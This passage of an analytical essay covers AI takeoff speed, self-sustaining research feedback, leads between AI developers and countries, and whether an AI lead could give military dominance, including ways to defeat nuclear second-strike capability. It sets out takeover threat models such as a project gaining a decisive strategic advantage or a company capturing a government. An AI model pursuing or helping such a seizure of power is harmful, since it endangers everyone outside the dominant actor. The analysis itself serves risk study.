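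AI has also done some harder research. Chan and colleagues report that it has found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and that an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference (workshops can have laxer standards than the conference itself). But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

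### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a real doubling of the pace of progress wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion had begun, because progress could later slow down. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would still speed up if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing. If it would, they call the acceleration self-sustaining.

In their model, this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

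- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes from a given growth in research effort
- the growth in research effort that comes from better AI
- the improvement in AI that comes from more efficient algorithms

They set the return on research effort at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on AI's abilities, which means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on Epoch's index. Nobody has measured how much research effort increases as AI improves, so they calculate how large the increase would have to be. It would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

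Suppose a company releases a model that scores one point higher. If its researchers get 15% more done with it, they make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to gain another point, and the cycle can repeat. If they get only 9% more done, the next gain is smaller, and the gains keep shrinking unless somebody adds more chips or people.

Cunningham and colleagues arrive at 9% by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

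The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff may have overestimated their gains, and research effort includes experiments as well as people, so it rises by less than staff productivity does. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent surge. If productivity doubled over the last four points, the gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that pretraining algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. If effort has recently grown faster than threefold, as OpenAI's spending on agents suggests, the threshold rises again. It is therefore a reasonable central guess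 that feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but a plausible change to a single input can reverse that conclusion. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

Automating research would multiply the supply of labour, but not the supply of chips for experiments. This matters because experiments use far more computing power than the final training runs of the models that companies release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs in 2024.

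The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important and a company gets 100 times as much research labour with the same chips. Its research output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, but less than doubles if it is ½.

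In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing power, using changes in their relative prices. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model: in one, labour and computing power are substitutes, which makes an intelligence explosion possible on existing chips, and in the other they are complements, which rules it out.

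The two versions disagree because they count experiments differently. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, companies bought far more computing power per researcher, which makes it look easy to substitute computing power for researchers. But frontier models were also growing. If an experiment must be a certain fraction of a frontier model's size to be informative, experiments grew too, and the extra computing power didn't allow many more of them. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, as Chan and colleagues explain, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and frontier models by the same proportion.

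Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this. But some improvements only help at large scale, so a company that tested them on small models would miss them. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and the evidence doesn't strongly favor either version.

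### The case for taking an explosion seriously

Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but not that one has begun. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI hasn't yet made research productive enough to trigger one, but think newer systems are probably getting close. Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

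Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million human researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day, and an AI uses about 500,000 on a task that might take a human researcher a day. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may well be wrong.

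Chan and colleagues use historical estimates of diminishing returns for three fields of AI research. The central estimates of the returns ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but for two of the fields the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. If the central estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

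That calculation depends on the sizes of λ and β, not only on a returns ratio above 1. It averages the three fields to get λ = 1.4 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. Jones's model caps λ at 1, and a higher value means that adding researchers somehow makes each one more productive. With the same returns ratio but a β of 0.25, the median in Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling would take about 93% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about five years. Both cases are explosions in the mathematical sense, but governments and rival companies would have far more time to respond to the slower one.

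Chan and colleagues have less evidence on the other obstacles. They say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress. Developers can improve a model repeatedly after its initial training, but nobody knows how much it can improve this way. Data could also run short, since the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. AI can generate its own training data in fields where it can check its answers quickly, such as mathematics and programming. This helps with AI research but less with biology.

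### Use in the economy

The use of AI in the economy has moved slowest. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. But AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and their customers probably get more value than they pay for.

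One would expect to see the effects first in programming, but there too output has grown faster than results. Whitfill and others found in March 2026 that many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming test, wouldn't be good enough to merge into the software they were meant for. Someone has to review each change, decide whether the product needs it and fix what it breaks.

The need for permission also slows progress. In a simulation by Luuk, a very intelligent agent working in a digital field finished its discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents waited equally long for approval. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but banks, hospitals and ministries have many such steps.

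Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate in narrow areas well before it does so broadly, for example in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result. Events in mathematics fit this expectation. In late November 2026, the AI blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. An AI that can do this may still be of little help to a company that can't specify exactly what a correct answer would look like.

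The effect on premise 1 depends on whether AI research is among the kinds of work that AI speeds up early. Much of it is digital and easy to measure, so it could accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changes. That would fit the view that the world still looks ordinary when somebody gains overwhelming power. But success at choosing research problems is harder to measure than success at making code run faster, and AI may remain weaker at it. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would also limit the revenue that pays for new chips. Local opposition is already holding back some computing capacity, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

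### Forecasts and how to test them

Forecasters have changed their minds often. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

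Part of the trouble was that the group's model depended on METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in August that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. This is closer to what they want to know but harder to measure, as the gap between fourfold and twofold productivity gains in the surveys suggests.

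After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. That is a big change to base on one speedup estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3, particularly when the underlying evidence is secret.

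Others have moved in the same direction but not as far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he thinks some people are overreacting. Christiano, long the leading gradualist and now on OpenAI's board, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones describes fears of a catastrophe that soon as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom still think in terms of a few years.

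In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study were much more cautious. The median probability they gave to effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. If METR is right about Anthropic, a threefold acceleration no longer looks so unlikely, although the study and the November report measured different things.

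The fast forecasts would gain a lot of support if METR, or someone else with access, found in 2027 that the pace had doubled again while the supply of chips and researchers grew no faster than before. Supply matters here because a company can also speed up progress by spending more. Gains of well over 15% in research effort for each point on Epoch's index would also be strong evidence if they were measured in controlled trials, not by asking staff.

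Forecasts of a slower takeoff would be more plausible if the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI kept falling behind METR's trend, or if companies multiplied their spending on agents and gained less from each increase. A slowdown in the supply of chips would be especially informative, because if progress slowed in proportion, that would indicate that extra AI labour couldn't replace computing power. Companies could test this without a shortage by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computing power and comparing the results. That experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest first asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

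In November OpenAI took a step towards a public measure by publishing figures on how its models' perplexity in pretraining (how badly they predict text) had improved over time. It proposed that other companies do the same to help set the pace of development. Perplexity doesn't have a 16-hour ceiling, but predicting text better isn't the same as doing better research. The AI Futures Project's forecast will be easier to judge. It will have been wrong if, by the end of 2027, nobody has deliberately slowed down and the leading companies would still be unwilling to give up their human researchers.

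## How far ahead the first developer would be

Even in a fast takeoff, the first developer might not get far ahead, because its rivals could go through the same takeoff a few weeks or months later. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the usual argument for racing as depending on a period in which one actor controls AGI and its competitors don't. The leader's head start determines how long that period lasts, and the capability gap determines what the leader could do with it.

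### From months to multiples

If effective compute doubles at a steady rate, the gap follows from the lead:

gap = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If effective compute doubles every six months, a developer with a four-month lead has 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as much as its follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the developer 2^4, or 16, times as much. At the recent growth rate of 12- to 15-fold a year, effective compute doubles about every three months, and the leader has about 2.4 times as much.

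An AI's capability grows more slowly than its effective compute. If each doubling adds about 4.5 points to an AI's score on Epoch's index, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for training compute, a 1.6-fold gap amounts to about 3 points and a 16-fold gap to about 18. At the recent pace, 18 points is more than a year of progress.

The gap takes time to grow. Suppose the leader switches from doubling every six months to doubling every month on 1 January, and the follower does the same on 1 May. In those four months the leader doubles four times and the follower less than once, so the gap widens from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 16. It stays at 16 while both double every month, with the follower still reaching each level four months after the leader. Once the leader slows down, perhaps because its software is nearing a limit, the follower keeps doubling monthly for another four months and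 most of the gap disappears. A leader that wants a permanent benefit from its lead has to secure it before the gap shrinks.

All this assumes that the follower can repeat the leader's research at the same speed, which it can't do with far fewer chips. In the standard growth equation, the pace of research is proportional to C^λ, where C is computing power and λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power progresses at about a quarter of the leader's pace from the same starting point. Research that takes the leader three months would then take the follower a year, so a follower that began it four months after the leader would finish thirteen months behind.

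The leader can also withhold its best systems. If its internal model is three months ahead of the one it sells, and the follower is four months behind that commercial model, the real lead is seven months. At monthly doublings that is a 128-fold gap, but outsiders would calculate a 16-fold one. The leader can still use the hidden model for research, and rivals can't learn from a model they have no access to. The leader gives up some revenue by withholding it, but can limit the loss by selling a weaker version.

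### Could one project outpace the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far ahead the first developer would be in their 2008 debate and again in person in 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction from the debate of a "fast, local increase in capability". By fast he meant weeks or hours, and he expected the resulting AI to be "way the hell smarter than anything else around". It could then quickly make technological advances that would take people decades. He expected the gains to stay in one place because the AI would be improving the same abilities it used to improve itself, so it would need little from anyone else.

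Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten describes his view, many people invent and improve many technologies, and each invention gives others something to build on, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and then to railways. No inventor gets ahead of the economy, because each relies on what the others have made. Hanson accepted that AI would help to improve AI, but he doubted that one system could do without the knowledge and tools of the rest of society.

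The development of AI since then gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Developers share published research and train their models on text written by millions of people, as Hanson would expect. But a single model from one company can now do a very wide range of work, and only a few companies can afford to build the best ones, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. The dispute remains unsettled because no AI has yet improved itself strongly enough to test it.

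Kokotajlo showed in his essay for AI Impacts that one project could pull away without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common argument on Hanson's side. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 discoveries a year and the leading project makes 10 that it keeps secret. The project can use all 100, even though it made only a tenth of them, while everyone else can use only 90.

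Christiano objected that besides publishing ideas or hiding them, companies sell each other the use of their private technology. A project that sells nothing therefore earns less and can buy fewer chips and other inputs. Kokotajlo answered that investors had funded AI companies through years of losses, and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. The second answer is better because, if the economy were growing very fast, private investors in a project that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with its rivals' investors, while tax revenue would grow with the economy.

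### Thirty years of history in four months

Kokotajlo's larger argument in that 2019 essay is that one project could come to dominate even without a fast takeoff. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead would be between 3 years and about four months. Technology companies quite often have leads of that size. He put the chance that such a takeoff would give one project the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

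The historical premise is questionable. One reader pointed out that a Germany transported from 1939 to 1910 would run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't supply its tanks. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. A company with much better software than anyone else would have a similar problem if it still had to rely on other companies' factories.

Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country had already done this. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He argued that a whole economy leaks much more over several decades than one company does over a few months. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb.

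He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his mistake was to confuse a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a field makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else has, the leader is a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 100 discoveries put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 unshared discoveries to stay a year ahead.

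Kokotajlo compares two developers to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. But if most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks to a fraction of three seconds. The wind represents public research, which provides 90% of the leader's new discoveries in his example. The leader makes the other 10% itself.

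So it matters a great deal whether the acceleration comes from each developer's own AI or from discoveries and tools that everyone can use:

| | Doubling time | Lead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeoff | 6 months | 4 months | 1.6 times |
| Takeoff driven by each developer's own AI | 1 month | 4 months | 16 times |
| Takeoff driven by shared discoveries and tools | 1 month | 20 days | 1.6 times |

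When another reader suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". The original argument would still fail, because in the shared case the lead in ideas doesn't grow either.

He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage during a takeoff of this kind, and that such leads are fairly common today. But he no longer claims that the leader would have a good chance of keeping one. In the discussion below the review, he said the correction led to nearly the opposite conclusion wherever many developers share in the takeoff. He makes an exception for a takeoff in which one corporation does about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start. He thinks that share would probably be enough, but he offers no calculation for it.

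Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He didn't think a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the US if it could use its technology to gain control of the government, through lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery".

### How long leads last now

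OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for 100 days. Epoch counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but that figure counts changes of model, and sometimes a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days with o1-mini and then o1, so the seven-week median makes the companies look more evenly matched than they were.

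The leading companies have nevertheless been close. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks later. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, roughly show how quickly frontier abilities become widely available. From January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) count an open model as having caught up when the older closed model isn't significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher outright. Six months seems more realistic, because the frontier takes six or seven months to gain 8 points. Even that is probably too low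 whenever companies have stronger models they haven't released.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a furniture assembly benchmark, which tests visual and spatial reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months. On the index it uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

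The gap between countries has been larger than the gap between the leading companies. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. If these lags stayed the same during a takeoff, they would be worth the following:

| Lead today | Gap with a doubling every 6 months | Gap with a doubling every month | Speed-up needed to equal 30 industrial years |
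|---|---|---|---|
| One model's median time in first place: 7 weeks | 1.2 times | 3 times | about 220 times |
| Closed over open-weight models: 4 months | 1.6 times | 16 times | 90 times |
| American over Chinese models: 7 months | 2.2 times | 128 times | about 50 times |

By Kokotajlo's conversion, a seven-week lead isn't enough even if history runs 100 times faster, while a seven-month lead could be enough only in the upper half of his range.

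### How followers catch up

**Published research and staff** spread ideas even when the finished product stays private. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that just knowing something is possible helps other companies, because they then put much more effort into it.

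But ideas and people also move towards the leader. The big companies read academic papers and their rivals' open research, and they can pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore doubts that a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could make up the difference by copying.

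**Distillation** helps followers more. A company sends a stronger model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters or code, so it can do this with any model sold to the public. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model.

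These smaller models show how much distillation can transfer. On a mathematics benchmark, R1 scored 97.3%, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% after training on R1's outputs. On difficult science questions, they scored 71.5% and 62.1%, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but probably can't eliminate it. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, which is another reason to think the measured lags are too short.

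**Stealing a model's parameters** would be the quickest way to catch up. Rebuilding a rival's innovation usually takes a new training run of perhaps three months, and a leader that doubles its effective compute every month would have eight times as much by then. A thief with the finished model could skip the training, though it would still need enough chips to run the model and people who could improve it. Stolen code or research notes would be less useful, because the thief's engineers would have to learn to use them while the leader kept advancing.

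Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, because spying depends on people infiltrating other organisations. That seems doubtful now that AI systems can do serious hacking, but AI can also help companies defend themselves, and he admitted that the effect could go either way.

**Secrecy** blocks some of these routes. Companies can hide their models' reasoning, which makes distillation harder, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026. The most thorough defence is not to release the model at all. Secrecy also tends to favour one tightly run project over a large coalition, because a coalition has to stop hundreds of organisations from leaking secrets.

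**Chip controls** restrict something a follower can't copy by asking a chatbot questions. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and recently tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and other companies may find ways to smuggle or rent what they need. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips of its own.

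### Why takeoff leads could be different

Today's lags come from a period in which companies sold their best models soon after finishing them and human researchers did most of the thinking. A takeoff could change both. Hiring a rival's researchers would reveal less if AI made most of the discoveries, and rivals could not distill a model that only its developer could use. Epoch AI also expects that in a few years AI will speed up research enough for the companies with the most chips to pull further ahead, because they can run more copies of the best AI researchers. It expects this even if those companies' share of the world's chips stays the same.

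Other factors would help followers. Followers would also have AI researchers, and could use them to work out how the leader's system was built. The leader might pause development to make its system safe, or lose time to sabotage. If software progress reached its limits early, followers would reach the same limits a few months later.

Current data are therefore a better guide to the lead at the start of a takeoff than to the lead halfway through. The leading American companies would probably start within a few months of each other, and they all have a lot of chips. To get far ahead of the rest, one of them would need an advantage that its rivals couldn't buy or copy, such as a breakthrough it kept secret for many months while using it to speed up its own research. Chinese developers would start further behind and with far less computing power, so their lag could grow even if they understood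 everything the leaders were doing. This makes Premise 2 easier to believe about the United States than about any single company.

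## Whether a lead in AI would give military dominance

A country can have much better AI than its rivals and still have no power over them. To turn the capability gap into world domination by military means, it would have to

1. use its AI to design weapons or hacking tools that rivals can't counter
2. produce and deploy them in large numbers before rivals catch up
3. find a way to attack or threaten nuclear-armed states without suffering nuclear retaliation
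4. be confident enough that all of this would work to act on it.

A company would also need a government's forces and factories, so this route is mainly open to states, and in practice to the United States and China.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND give a broader list of "five hard national security problems" that AGI could cause. The political scientist James Fearon quotes the list in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025): the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, non-experts who can develop weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, and greater strategic instability. Only the first two would make one country dominant, and the shift in power would come largely through the economy. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the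 Atomic Screw* describes a wonder weapon as something that could override cyber defences, disable an enemy's command systems and outperform anything the enemy had.

### The case for a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him, explain the reasoning behind this view. AGI could automate most labour, and large numbers of AI systems working together could make technology and the economy advance much faster. The leader's better technology and greater wealth would then give it superior military force.

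In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that superintelligence would be more than a new weapon because it would speed up all later military innovation. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A country with subnuclear dominance might have drones far better than anyone else's, or a cyberweapon that could wreck a whole state's infrastructure, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a strategic monopoly could prevent nuclear retaliation too, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

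Military dominance below the nuclear level would still matter a great deal. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the leader in AI could probably overpower most of the rest if their nuclear-armed allies stayed out. Fearon accepts that the first country to make good use of AI on the battlefield might gain territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones.

Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once more than one country had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. Hacking could also discourage complicated attacks, because neither side would know whether its own systems would fail. If only one side could hack the other, it might gain a lot in the short run, but Fearon says he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

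He is more confident that there would be a delay between having an idea for a weapon and being able to use it. Somebody has to build the factories, train the forces and make thousands of small decisions, and AI can't simply settle the disagreements these involve. American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months, which is a long time in software but hardly enough to build a fleet. The leader would need either a much longer lead or factories that worked far faster than today's.

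### The conquistador analogy

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country that alone had superintelligence could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Kokotajlo made the comparison in more detail in a 2020 essay about Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a huge region quickly, even with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents.

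Cortés landed in 1519 with only about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532.

The Spanish conquests also depended on local allies, disease and civil war. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He came back with tens of thousands of local allies, who vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. The most important came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession.

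Albuquerque's campaigns are a better test of what technology can do, because the people he fought had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. The Portuguese took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz and controlled much of the sea trade, but they didn't conquer the large states inland. After readers stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption.

Smallpox and local allies helped Spain conquer the Aztecs. A country leading in AI would have no equivalent of smallpox unless it was willing to use a biological weapon, and it would then have to protect its own people from the disease. Local allies are easier to imagine, since governments or factions might side with the expected winner in return for its technology. But a nuclear power that is losing a war can destroy the winner's cities, which the Aztecs could not do.

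### What it would take to escape retaliation

Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country can use them to devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Fearon compares earlier wars between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, because the outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk.

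Military dominance therefore depends on overcoming second-strike capability, which is a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast three ways an attacker could try to remove this capability. The attacker could destroy all the country's nuclear weapons before it launched them, disable the systems that carry launch orders, or build defences good enough to stop the missiles.

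**Destroying the weapons** would require finding all of them at the same moment. Submarines are usually the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and track every submarine. AI could help by picking out faint signals in data from many sensors, but the attacker would still need sensors in place, and the other side could jam them or mislead them with decoys. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

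Submarines haven't always been equally safe from detection. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. AI might be even better at finding missile launchers that move by road, because it can search satellite images much faster than people can. Defenders have cheap ways to respond, such as netting and dummy vehicles.

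**Disabling the command systems** may be the most plausible use of AI against a nuclear deterrent, because it depends on hacking. But countries can isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks and add backups. Fearon also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target recovered.

Missile defence would have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a country that feared for its survival could look for other ways to deliver a bomb.

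### The arithmetic of near-success

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each of them. The chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The results for other cases are:

| Weapons | Chance of stopping each | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
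| 100 | 95% | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 5 | 99% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.5 | 39% |

An attacker can make the task easier by combining methods. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 400 weapons on the ground or at sea, and a 95% chance of shooting down each one that survives. On average one weapon still gets through, and the chance that at least one does is again 63%, but neither the strike nor the defence has to be 99% reliable.

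These figures assume that the chance of stopping each weapon is independent of the others, which is unlikely because one software fault or mistaken assumption could make the whole attack fail. If the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping all 100 weapons and a 1% chance of stopping none, an average of one still gets through, but the attacker now risks all 100 arriving. Failures would also come in groups because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

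A ruthless leader might accept the loss of a city in exchange for world domination, but most leaders probably wouldn't. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during the few years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

### Nobody can rehearse the attack

The probabilities in the table are invented. A real attacker would have to estimate them, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that it couldn't test a first strike or an attack on command systems against its real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be certain enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

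The attacker could test some of the parts by checking an AI's tracking against its own submarines, or by confirming the position of a foreign submarine the AI had found. But it couldn't confirm that the AI had found every submarine, because it would have no record of the ones the AI had missed. AI could improve the simulations, as Fearon grants, but nobody would have data from a real attack to check them against.

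This also makes it harder to dominate a rival by threats alone. The rival has to believe that the leader could disarm it, and the leader can't easily prove that without giving away how. If the leader showed that it had broken into the rival's command system, for example, the rival would repair the system.

### Countermeasures have to be affordable

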